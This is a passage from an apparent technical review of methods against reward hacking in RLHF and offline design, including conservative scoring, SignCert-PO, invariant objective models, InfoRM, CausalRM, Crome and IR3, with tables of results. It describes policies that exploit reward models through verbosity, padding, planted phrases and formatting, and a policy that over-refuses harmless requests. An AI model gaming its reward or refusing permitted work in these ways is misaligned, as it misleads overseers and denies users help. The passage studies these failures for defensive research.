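Best-of-n sampling has no training run in which to add a penalty, so a conservative version has to change the scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network that predicts the reward model's internal features for a response. They train it only on ordinary responses from the language model. Its error should then be small on familiar text and large on unusual text, and the selection score becomes

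r(y) − λ · (prediction error)²

The idea reverses a technique from exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations in which its predictions fail.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model and judged each response by whether its answer was correct. They trained the predictor on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which goes beyond mathematics. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

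| Test | Reward only: peak, then n = 512 | Penalty only: peak, then n = 512 | Both: peak, then n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution adds 9.6 points at n = 512. The 15.5 per cent improvement that Yu and colleagues report compares caution's peak score with the ordinary method's final score. Accuracy with caution also drops by 1.5 points after its peak, although they say it rises steadily with n.

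Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error and ignoring its reward (the penalty-only column) gives almost the whole gain on GSM8K and does better than combining the penalty with the reward on the other tests. So once the penalty was in place, the reward added little or did harm. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to a long wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th of 1,000.

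The prediction target also matters. When the second network predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than a simple one because it learned to predict the features of unusual responses too.

### How easily could the update change direction?

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from how GRPO updates a policy. The algorithm samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage, its reward minus the group's average. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An error in the reward model does most harm when it gives the advantage the wrong sign.

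The reward model's last step is a weighted sum of internal features h. If the weights change by a vector of length s, the advantage of response j changes by at most s · ‖hⱼ − h̄‖, where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, with features at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Then Δ is 0.25 for the typical response and 0.05 for the unusual one. The typical response keeps an advantage of 0.3, while the unusual one's advantage becomes −0.5, so training makes it less probable. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of the advantages in each batch changes sign (40 per cent in one experiment).

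This is conservative only for responses that the reward model favours. If an unusual response has a negative advantage, the method raises that advantage, and training may even make the response more probable. The method measures how unusual a response is by comparing it with the rest of the group, not with the reward model's data, so it can work with a downloaded reward model whose data is unavailable.

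Ono and colleagues trained policies from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to summarise forum posts (TL;DR) and to follow instructions (AlpacaFarm). A stronger model judged their outputs against human-written reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent. The baseline is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Variance penalty | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
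|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six settings, but its lead is large in only two of them. AdvPO, a pessimistic method missing from the table, came within three points of it in three of the others. Many of the baseline figures come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the gold win rate, which nobody could do in real use.

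Of the older defences, the variance penalty did worse than ordinary training in all four summarisation settings, and it left the smallest model's policy worse than before training. The penalty used an ensemble of three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones did not help the smallest policy. BSPO beat ordinary training in four settings and did much worse in the other two, so its results were much less consistent than in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

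### Current use of KL penalties

None of these methods has displaced the KL penalty in training on human preferences. Hahami and colleagues (2026) and Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) both treat the penalised objective as standard. Ono and colleagues also kept the penalty, and tested what happens when it is very weak. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without their method, SignCert-PO. At β = 0.01, SignCert-PO won 60 per cent of comparisons and Dr. GRPO won 21 per cent. Dr. GRPO's gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell. Even the peak was below SignCert-PO's final level, so stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would not have closed the gap.

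Several recipes for training models to reason drop the divergence penalty, including DAPO and the original version of Dr. GRPO, both from 2025. They train on mathematics problems with known answers, and a program checks each final answer. "Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training", which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that this removes the worry about distribution shift, since there is no learned reward model to become less accurate as the policy changes. "DAPO" argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so there is no point in holding it close. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference policy during training.

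The argument about distribution shift does not apply to learned rewards. The collapse at β = 0.001 illustrates this, since it occurred under Dr. GRPO with a reward model in place of the answer checker. Wang and colleagues do omit the penalty from preference training, arguing that their method corrects the reward itself. But one version of the method still uses the policy's KL divergence to decide how large an error in the reward to guard against.

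## The case for invariance: matching the representations of optimised and training designs

The defences described so far either lower the scores of unfamiliar inputs or penalise the policy for divergence. Invariant objective models (IOM), which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2022 for offline design, instead match the features of optimised designs to those of the dataset. Qi and colleagues report that IOM did better than the best earlier methods on several Design-Bench tasks.

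### Design as a problem of domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means training a model on examples from one setting (the source domain) to predict accurately in another (the target domain), where outcomes are unmeasured. A common approach is to match the two domains' feature distributions.

*Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (Johansson, Shalit and Sontag, 2016) applies this idea to medical records. A record shows how a patient's blood sugar responded to medication A, but not how it would have responded to medication B. Comparing the two drugs for every patient therefore requires predictions for an imaginary population in which each patient took the other drug. If almost no men took medication A, predictions of how men respond to it are unreliable, and the model should rely less on the patient's sex. Johansson and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that grows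 with the difference between the feature distributions of the real and imaginary populations. They also warn against discarding every feature that differs between treatment groups, since some of these features may strongly predict the outcome.

Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, extended the method to sequences of decisions. They wanted to predict how patients would fare under a new treatment policy, using records from doctors who followed a different one. Their bound on the prediction error has two main parts. One is the model's error on recorded decisions that agree with the new policy. The other is the distance between the features of patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would and the features of patients whose doctors did not. The patient's original state must always be recoverable from the features. IOM has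 no such requirement, and its defence depends on the features losing information.

More recent work on treatment effects trains the features adversarially, as IOM does. In *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), one network learns to predict a patient's next treatment from the features, while training adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, uses feature matching as a baseline because such methods usually come within one standard deviation of the best method in large evaluations. This supports IOM only indirectly, because IOM's target domain changes as the optimiser searches.

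In IOM the source domain is the dataset and the target domain is the set of designs the optimiser produces. Qi and colleagues accept that no method can predict accurately on an arbitrary unseen distribution. But in design the algorithm also chooses the target domain, so it can reject a design whose features do not match the data and look for another. A hospital, by contrast, cannot exchange its patients for others whose outcomes are easier to predict.

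Theoretical work supports the aim of making predictions accurate on the designs that the optimiser reaches. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* considers the maximum coverage problem, in which a limited number of sets must be chosen to contain as many elements as possible between them. With full access to the true objective, a greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful set at each step, always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. With only a dataset of scored choices, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction. A model can still learn to predict the coverage of nearly all choices well, but the few it gets wrong can include all the good ones. The paper then proves that accuracy on the choices a greedy search examines is enough to restore a guarantee. It does not show how to achieve that accuracy, and matching the features does not by itself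 make the predictions accurate.

### How IOM trains the learned objective

The learned objective consists of a representation φ, which turns a design x into a feature vector φ(x), and a predictor f̂, which turns that vector into a score. Both are neural networks with two hidden layers. Qi and colleagues also keep 128 designs, called particles, which start as random draws from the dataset and serve as the optimiser's current output. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish feature vectors of designs in the dataset from those of particles.

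Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of measured designs from the dataset.
2. Train the discriminator to separate their features from those of the particles.
3. Adjust φ and f̂ by one gradient step, to predict the measured scores better and to make the discriminator's task harder.
4. Move each particle by one step of gradient ascent on the predicted score.

The third step lowers the loss

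(1/n) Σᵢ (f̂(φ(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)² + λ · disc(P_data, P_opt)

where P_data is the distribution of features over the dataset, P_opt is the distribution of features over the particles, disc measures the difference between the two, and λ sets the weight of matching relative to regression. The particles have no measured scores, so they affect the model only through the second term.

COMs restart a 50-step search from the dataset in every round of training, while IOM keeps the same particles and moves them one step per round. The published algorithm also lists 50 as the number of ascent steps from the dataset, but its loop does not show where that limit applies.

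Several measures could serve as disc, and Qi and colleagues use the χ² discrepancy. It compares how common each kind of feature vector is in the two sets. If a kind makes up a share p of the dataset and q of the particles, it contributes

(p − q)² / (p + q)

and the discrepancy is the sum over all kinds. The sum is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. In the earlier example of two kinds of design, kind A made up 75 per cent of the dataset and 25 per cent of the optimiser's endpoints, and kind B the reverse. If the features keep A and B apart, each kind contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the features of A and B are the same, the total is 0.

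Computing this sum directly is infeasible for feature vectors with many dimensions, so the discriminator estimates it. Suppose the discriminator learns by least squares to output 1 for features from the dataset and −1 for features from particles. Where the two are equally common, its best output is 0, which is off by 1 from either target. Its lowest achievable squared error is therefore largest when the distributions are identical, and the drop below that maximum is proportional to the discrepancy. Least-squares generative adversarial networks use this method to generate images, and in IOM the representation takes the place of the image generator.

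### Why predictions for distant designs return to the average

Suppose a design is a single number x. The dataset contains designs spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the true score rises steadily from 40 to 60 over this range, so the average is 50. Beyond 10 the true score falls, reaching 30 at x = 20, but the dataset has no measurements there. A model fitted by regression alone may continue the upward trend and predict 80 at x = 20. Gradient ascent on this model then moves past the best design, x = 10, and out of the range of the data.

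With IOM, the particles also start to move beyond 10, and training pushes their features towards those of the dataset. The further the particles have moved, the easier their features are to match. A network usually gives similar features to similar designs, so training can't change the features at x = 10.5 much without also changing them at x = 10, where the network has a measured score to fit. At x = 20 there is no measured design nearby, so training can change the features there with little effect on the fit.

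The predictor receives only the features, so once the features match, the predictions must match too. The average prediction over the distant particles then equals the dataset average of 50. The best measured design has a prediction of about 60, so a search that goes far beyond the data ends up with predictions about ten points lower on average.

| Design | True score | Regression alone | Lower bound | IOM, if distant features match |
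|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 or less | about 50 |
| x = 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 or less | about 60 |
| x = 20 | 30 | 80 | 30 or less | about 50 |

IOM's prediction of 50 at x = 20 is 20 points too high, so its predictions are not a lower bound on the true score. They do not need to be, as long as the search can find something better within the data. A lower bound would also prevent the search from choosing x = 20, but it allows any prediction below 30. If the true score there were 70, IOM would undervalue the design by 20 points, while a lower bound could undervalue it by any amount. The main attraction of IOM over pushing scores down is that the size of its error on an unfamiliar design depends on how unusual the design's true score is. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues also report that IOM distorts the learned function less than COMs do.

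The particles' predictions return to the average as a group, but at any moment some distant design can still have a prediction as high as the best in the data. Suppose 128 particles lay beyond the data and their features matched the dataset's perfectly. Their predictions would then have the same spread as those in the dataset, from 40 to 60. Gradient ascent would move the particles towards the designs with predictions near 60, and their features would concentrate around those that give high predictions. The discriminator could then distinguish them from the dataset again, and the next rounds of training would lower their predictions.

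The average is also less effective at keeping a search near the data when the search starts from a poor design. A particle that starts at a measured design scoring 42 gains eight points by moving to a distant region where the model predicts the average of 50. Many particles start below the average because they start from random designs in the dataset. An engineer who builds only the designs with the highest predictions would usually reject those particles, but the particles would still have made no real progress.

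In the algorithm that Qi and colleagues run, the matching term does not guarantee mediocre predictions for optimised designs far from the data, although Kim and colleagues write in their review that it does. The formal version of the problem optimises the particles' distribution while accounting for how φ and f̂ will be retrained to match it. Moving far from the data would then bring no gain, so the particles would stay close. Because the full problem takes too much computation to solve, the practical algorithm alternates single gradient steps instead. Each particle moves according to the current prediction, and φ and f̂ are corrected only afterwards. Whether the particles stay near the data therefore depends on how quickly the corrections take effect relative to the particles' movement.

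### The performance bound

Qi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true scores that IOM achieves. Let J be the average true score over a set of designs and Ĵ the average predicted score. For any distribution of designs π that the search might produce, with high probability,

J(π) ≥ J(data) + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(data)] − C · disc(P_data, P_π) − ε_model − ε_stat

The first term is the average true score in the dataset. The bracketed term is the gain the model predicts. The third term subtracts the difference between the two feature distributions, multiplied by a constant C. The last two terms account for the limits of the networks and the data. The table shows the bound for a short and a long search, using invented numbers.

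| Term | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score in the dataset | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted gain | +10 | +14 |
| Feature discrepancy times C | −4 | −10 |
| Model and statistical error | −3 | −3 |
| Guaranteed average true score | 53 | 51 |

The long search has the higher predicted gain but the lower guarantee. Matching features during training lowers the value in the third row, though it may also reduce the predicted gain. Unlike the bound for COMs, this bound does not improve when a model simply scores every unfamiliar design low.

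The proof compares the model's average error on the dataset with its average error on the particles. Regression makes the average error on the dataset close to zero. If the error at a design depends only on its features, and changes at a rate of at most C as the features change, then the two averages differ by at most C times the distance between the two feature distributions. So the average error on the particles is also small when those distributions are close.

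This argument needs three assumptions. The first, realisability, is that some representation and predictor of the kind used can approximate the true objective to within ε_model on average, for every distribution of designs the search might produce. Some of these distributions are far from the data, so the dataset can't confirm the assumption.

The second assumption is that the predictors are bounded and Lipschitz with respect to the features (the proof for COMs also uses Lipschitz functions). Neural networks with bounded weights satisfy this, although C may be very large. If C were 200 instead of 20 in the example above, the third row would be −40 for the short search and the guarantee would be far below the dataset's average.

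The third is a continuity condition, which Qi and colleagues state in an appendix. The true score must vary smoothly with the features that the model learned, so that designs with nearly the same features have nearly the same true score. This condition is needed because realisability only guarantees that a good representation exists, and training may find a different one.

The example of x = 20 breaks the continuity condition. Designs there have a true score of about 30, but full matching gives them the same features as designs that average 50. The discrepancy and the predicted gain are then both zero, so the bound, if it applied, would guarantee an average true score close to 50. The bound therefore applies only to designs whose features still carry information about the true score, whereas the return to the average protects the search by removing that information. If the search ends up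 among distant designs with matched features, the bound gives no protection.

The statistical term is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measured designs, so halving it takes about four times as much data. It grows only logarithmically with the number of representations, predictors and design distributions that the algorithm could have chosen.

The guarantee is relative to the average design in the dataset. This is a low standard, because an engineer can beat the average by building the best measured design. The comparison with the best design is in the appendix.

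### How large the matching weight can be

A larger λ makes the features match more closely but can make the predictions worse. Qi and colleagues remark that λ has to stay small when no accurate representation is also invariant. This can happen even when realisability holds, because the only features that predict the true score may also distinguish optimised designs from the dataset.

Suppose the true score is 50 for kind A and 60 for kind B, with A still making up 75 per cent of the dataset. A model that keeps the kinds apart predicts both scores exactly. A model that gives them the same features predicts the average, 52.5, for both, with a mean squared error of 18.75. When a quarter of the particles are of kind A, keeping the kinds apart adds 0.5λ to the loss. If the model can only keep them fully apart or merge them, merging gives the lower loss when λ exceeds 37.5.

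The particles then move towards kind B, which has the higher prediction. Once they are all of kind B, the discrepancy has risen from 0.5 to 1.2, and merging the kinds gives the lower loss if λ exceeds about 15.6. With λ = 20, the model therefore keeps the kinds apart at first and merges them after the particles have moved. It then loses the information that B is better, even though B makes up a quarter of the dataset and its scores were measured accurately. With λ = 10, the model keeps the kinds apart throughout, so the search can use the difference.

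A small λ preserves this difference but leaves the features unmatched, so the discrepancy term in the bound stays large. The bound is most informative when some representation both predicts accurately and matches the two distributions, and then a larger λ does little harm. An engineer cannot tell in advance whether such a representation exists, so Qi and colleagues choose λ using a validation set of measured designs, without access to the true objective.

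## The case for invariance in reward models: ignoring features that do not affect quality

Feature invariance aims to stop a reward model from using length at all, whereas feature matching does not correct a model that has learned to favour length from its training data. Suppose a reward model scores a response at its true quality plus 0.01 for every word. A policy gains 3 points by adding 300 words of padding, and a KL penalty offsets only some of that gain. If the weight on word count is zero, padding gains nothing, however far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The policy can still write a longer answer when the extra words improve it, which a KL penalty would discourage.

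The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting superficial features, such as verbosity and deferential formatting, as the most common form of reward hacking. It attributes this to such features being easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

Proponents define invariance in two ways. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and on the attributes of the answer that determine its quality, such as factuality and relevance. Two answers to the same question that are equal in those attributes should then get equal rewards, whatever their length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the reward to be statistically independent of every feature that does not cause quality.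 This condition is stricter, and a perfect reward model would violate it if thorough answers tended to be long, because longer answers would then deserve higher rewards on average.

Both conditions are hard to meet because the comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why. The standard way to fit a reward model r is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

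sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimises the average negative log of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded preferences. Rewarding length can lower this loss as much as rewarding thoroughness does, so something other than the comparisons has to separate the two.

Yang and colleagues describe two methods for limiting the influence of features that an engineer already suspects and can measure, such as length. ODIN (2024) splits the reward model's output into a quality part and a length part. A more general method from 2025 adds a penalty that limits the influence of any feature the engineer specifies, including sycophancy. Both methods leave the reward model exposed to features that nobody thought to specify, a limitation that the methods in the rest of this section try to avoid.

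### Compressing the representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend InfoRM, a reward model that they first presented in 2024. InfoRM limits how much information about a response can reach the reward. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be a pair of responses, Y the recorded preference between them, and S the representation from which the model computes their rewards. Training aims to maximise

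I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

The first term is the information the representation contains about the preference. The second is the information it contains about the responses beyond what it reveals about the preference, and β sets the weight of the penalty on this excess.

Neither term can be computed directly, so InfoRM optimises a bound on the objective. For each response x, an encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) in every dimension of the representation. The model then draws s = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and a small network g computes the reward from s. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

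−log sigmoid(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) + β · (KL_w + KL_l)

Each KL term is the divergence of that response's distribution from a standard normal. It has nothing to do with the divergence between policies. In one dimension it equals

½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

If a dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response, it adds no penalty and carries no information. To distinguish two kinds of response, it needs a different mean for each and a small standard deviation. With means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 per response. At β = 0.1, this dimension adds 0.46 to the loss for each pair, while a model that guesses at random has a preference loss of 0.69. Training therefore keeps the dimension only if it makes the preferences much easier to predict.

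InfoRM relies only on compression to identify spurious features. Compression should remove details that do little to predict preferences, including patterns that fit a few training pairs by coincidence. But length does predict preferences in the data, so information about length counts as information about preference in the objective. Length may also need only one dimension to represent while thoroughness needs several, so strong compression could even favour length over thoroughness.

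The policies Miao and colleagues trained with InfoRM usually beat those trained with a standard reward model, with GPT-4 as judge. The 2025 version also penalises responses with unusual representations, which makes the whole method partly conservative.

### Separating causal from non-causal features

Yang and colleagues extend InfoRM by dividing the representation in two. In their method, CausalRM, a language model first turns a prompt and response into a feature vector h. An encoder then computes two shorter vectors from h, a causal vector c and a non-causal vector n. The final layer, which computes the reward, receives only c. Training combines five losses:

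- The preference loss is the Bradley–Terry loss above, with rewards computed from c.
- A compression loss on c, the same as InfoRM's, discourages c from holding information that does not help to predict preferences.
- A reconstruction loss is the squared distance between h and a copy that another network rebuilds from c and n together. It pushes the encoder to put into n whatever it leaves out of c.
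- An adversarial loss makes n useless for predicting preferences. An extra network learns to predict the preference from n, and a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the encoder. The encoder therefore changes in whatever way makes the prediction worse.
- A compression loss on n stops that vector from growing without limit.

CausalRM needs no labels for spurious features, but none of its losses identifies which features are spurious. If length predicts preferences in the data, the preference loss favours encoding it in the causal vector c. The adversarial loss pushes it out of n, and the reconstruction loss penalises the encoder for discarding it. Only the compression loss on c discourages encoding length there, as in InfoRM. In theory, a spurious feature that predicts preferences well should therefore end up in c.

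Yang and colleagues added a spurious feature, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80 per cent of preferred responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones in a dataset of conversations, then trained reward models on the altered data. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30 per cent of each kind, so it no longer indicated which response was better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

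| Reward model | Original data | Data with the planted phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6 | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | −1.7 |

This is a severe test. If the phrase was added to each response independently, a model could get 80 per cent of the training pairs right by looking only at the phrase and guessing when both or neither response had it. That is better than any of these models did on the original data. In 42 per cent of the test pairs, only one response has the phrase, and in half of those it is the wrong response. A model that chose the response with the phrase whenever only one had it, and judged the other pairs as well as before, would score about 62 per cent. The standard model scored lower, which suggests that it also learned less about the content of the responses.

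CausalRM ignored the phrase almost completely, although its losses encourage using it. Compression may explain much of this, since InfoRM, which also uses compression, did far better than the standard model too. Length and flattery may be harder to remove than the phrase, because they are tied to the content of a response and the phrase is separate from it.

A second test measured sensitivity to length in mathematics. Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions by length and computed the average reward in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the groups. The other models' averages varied much more and were generally higher for shorter solutions, the opposite of the usual length bias. Using only preferred solutions is sensible because it reduces differences in quality between the groups. But a model whose rewards all lie in a narrow range would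 also have a small standard deviation, so the comparison is fair only if the models' rewards are on the same scale.

A reward model that resists a planted phrase can still produce a poor policy. In mathematics, the policy answered 66.9 per cent of questions correctly before reinforcement learning. Training with CausalRM raised this to 74.0 per cent and training with the standard reward model to 67.8, but training with InfoRM lowered it to 48.0. InfoRM's rewards kept rising as accuracy fell, so Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to exploitation. The collapse would have been hard to predict from InfoRM's accuracy on pairs of solutions, which was 66.1 per cent against 67.9 for the standard model. However, InfoRM competes with Yang and colleagues' own method, and other settings might have prevented the collapse.

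### Training on paraphrases

Another way to supply the missing knowledge is to alter responses in ways that should not affect their ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 such alterations to pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, and measures how often a reward model still prefers the better response. The alterations include adding typing errors, translating the text into Spanish and back several times, and putting ten quotation marks on either side of both the prompt and the response.

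Even leading reward models did much worse on the altered pairs, and sometimes worse than chance. In RewardBench, every correct solution to a mathematics problem puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. One alteration swapped the two formats, which cut the accuracy of some models from over 95 per cent to as low as 73. A high score on the original benchmark can therefore come partly from a spurious feature that the benchmark shares with the training data.

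Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and a paraphrase y′ written by another language model. With s as the score that people gave the response, the loss is

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

They set α to 10. A simpler alternative adds the paraphrase to the data with the same human score s. If s is 3 and the model predicts 3.5 for the response and 2.5 for the paraphrase, the loss is 0.5 in the simpler version and 10.25 in the consistency version, so training pushes the model much harder to bring the two predictions together.

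The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after the alterations.

| Part of the benchmark | Standard: original, altered | Consistency-trained: original, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6, 78.3 | 90.5, 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6, 54.1 | 66.4, 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6, 75.3 | 78.9, 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6, 65.9 | 84.9, 69.1 |

Consistency training reduced the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the altered ones in all four parts, and it did so more than adding the paraphrases as ordinary data. Wu and colleagues highlight that it roughly halved the drop on Chat Hard. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from higher accuracy on the altered ones. On Safety, the consistency-trained model was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs.

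On Chat Hard, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the consistency-trained model's by 6.4, so consistency training barely helped with the alteration it used. It helped more with the other alterations, reducing the average loss from 17.1 points to 8.9. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that training on paraphrases generalises. It may also mean that the penalty makes the reward less responsive to small changes of any kind, including some that matter, which would explain the lower accuracy on the original pairs.

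### Training on counterfactual pairs

A paraphrase can accidentally change the substance of an answer. Srivastava and colleagues ask a language model which attributes determine the quality of an answer to a given question, so they don't need to decide which features are spurious. Their method, Crome, uses these attributes to create two kinds of training pair.

In a causal pair, the language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, for example by introducing a factual error. The better version gets the label "preferred". This teaches the reward model to respond to factuality, but the rewrite may also change the length, so the reward model could again learn to reward length.

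A neutral pair is meant to prevent this. It puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is now any use, so the factual error no longer matters, but the difference in length remains. With Δ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The reward model can lower this loss by not rewarding length. Crome also makes neutral pairs from the original comparisons, to cover spurious features that do not change with quality. Robust reward model training (RRM), a 2024 method, also adds comparisons that do not depend on the question, but it does not rewrite answers to change particular attributes.

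The reasoning behind neutral pairs has a gap. The ties cover only irrelevant answers, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in those answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. But the proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, and neutral pairs are used partly because such changes do occur. The case for Crome therefore rests mainly on experiments.

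In the main experiments, with reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, Crome scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 82.5 for RRM and 81.2 for standard training. Crome gained most on safety and scored slightly below the standard model on ordinary chat. The table shows a further experiment, in which a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, identified the attributes and rewrote the answers. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced the reWordBench alterations themselves because the benchmark had not yet come out.

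| Training method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

Crome has the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, but the alterations lower its accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as they lower RRM's. Crome is therefore far from invariant, and its advantage over RRM seems to come mostly from scoring quality more accurately and only slightly from being less sensitive to surface features.

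Every version of Crome that included neutral pairs did better than one with causal pairs alone. On RewardBench, the best neutral pairs came from placing pairs of answers under unrelated questions. On reWordBench, they came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its own style.

If invariance removes opportunities for exploitation, its advantage should grow as optimisation gets stronger. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome in best-of-n sampling, using GPT-4 to compare the answer Crome selected with a standard reward model's choice. Crome's answer won 28.1 per cent of comparisons and lost 13.9 per cent at n = 4, and won 44.8 per cent and lost 21.9 per cent at n = 32. The lead grew only because there were fewer ties. Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at every n, so its advantage in those comparisons did not increase with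 the amount of optimisation, at least up to 32 samples.

### Finding the features that a policy exploits

In 2026, several groups looked for exploited features after training, so that an engineer could remove them without having to guess them in advance. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward model, and do not need access to that reward model. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum, given earlier, can be turned round to recover the reward from the policies:

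r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

To estimate this reward, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the one response from the trained policy when it is shown alongside four from the original policy. The constant Z is the same for all five responses, so it cancels out. In tests with known reward models, the recovered reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real one.

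Beigi and colleagues then break the recovered reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a vector of internal features as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. The last layer of the recovered reward model is linear, so each active pattern adds or subtracts a definite amount of reward. They compare these amounts between responses known to exploit the reward and ordinary responses. They flag a pattern if it raises the reward on the exploiting responses and its average there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

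For a policy that wrote overlong answers, this procedure flagged 22 patterns: eight of verbose elaboration, six of repetition, five of unnecessary caveats, and three of padding with lists. For a policy that refused too many requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusal phrases and appeals to safety. The reward from flagged patterns also helps to detect exploitation. In the length case, it ranked an exploiting response above an ordinary one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a simple rule based on length.

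Beigi and colleagues then trained the overcautious policy further on a reward that subtracted the flagged patterns. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so somebody must already have noticed it, but it then shows in detail which features the exploit relies on.

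*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model. It reports that the features behind unstable preferences form a distinct pattern, which lets an engineer detect the instability and intervene without retraining the model.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) produces explanations in words. It used 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model to identify six features that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Further training on data built from these features improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. But a numerical statement of uncertainty can improve an answer if the number is well founded, so a reward model that ignored all such statements would miss some real differences in quality.

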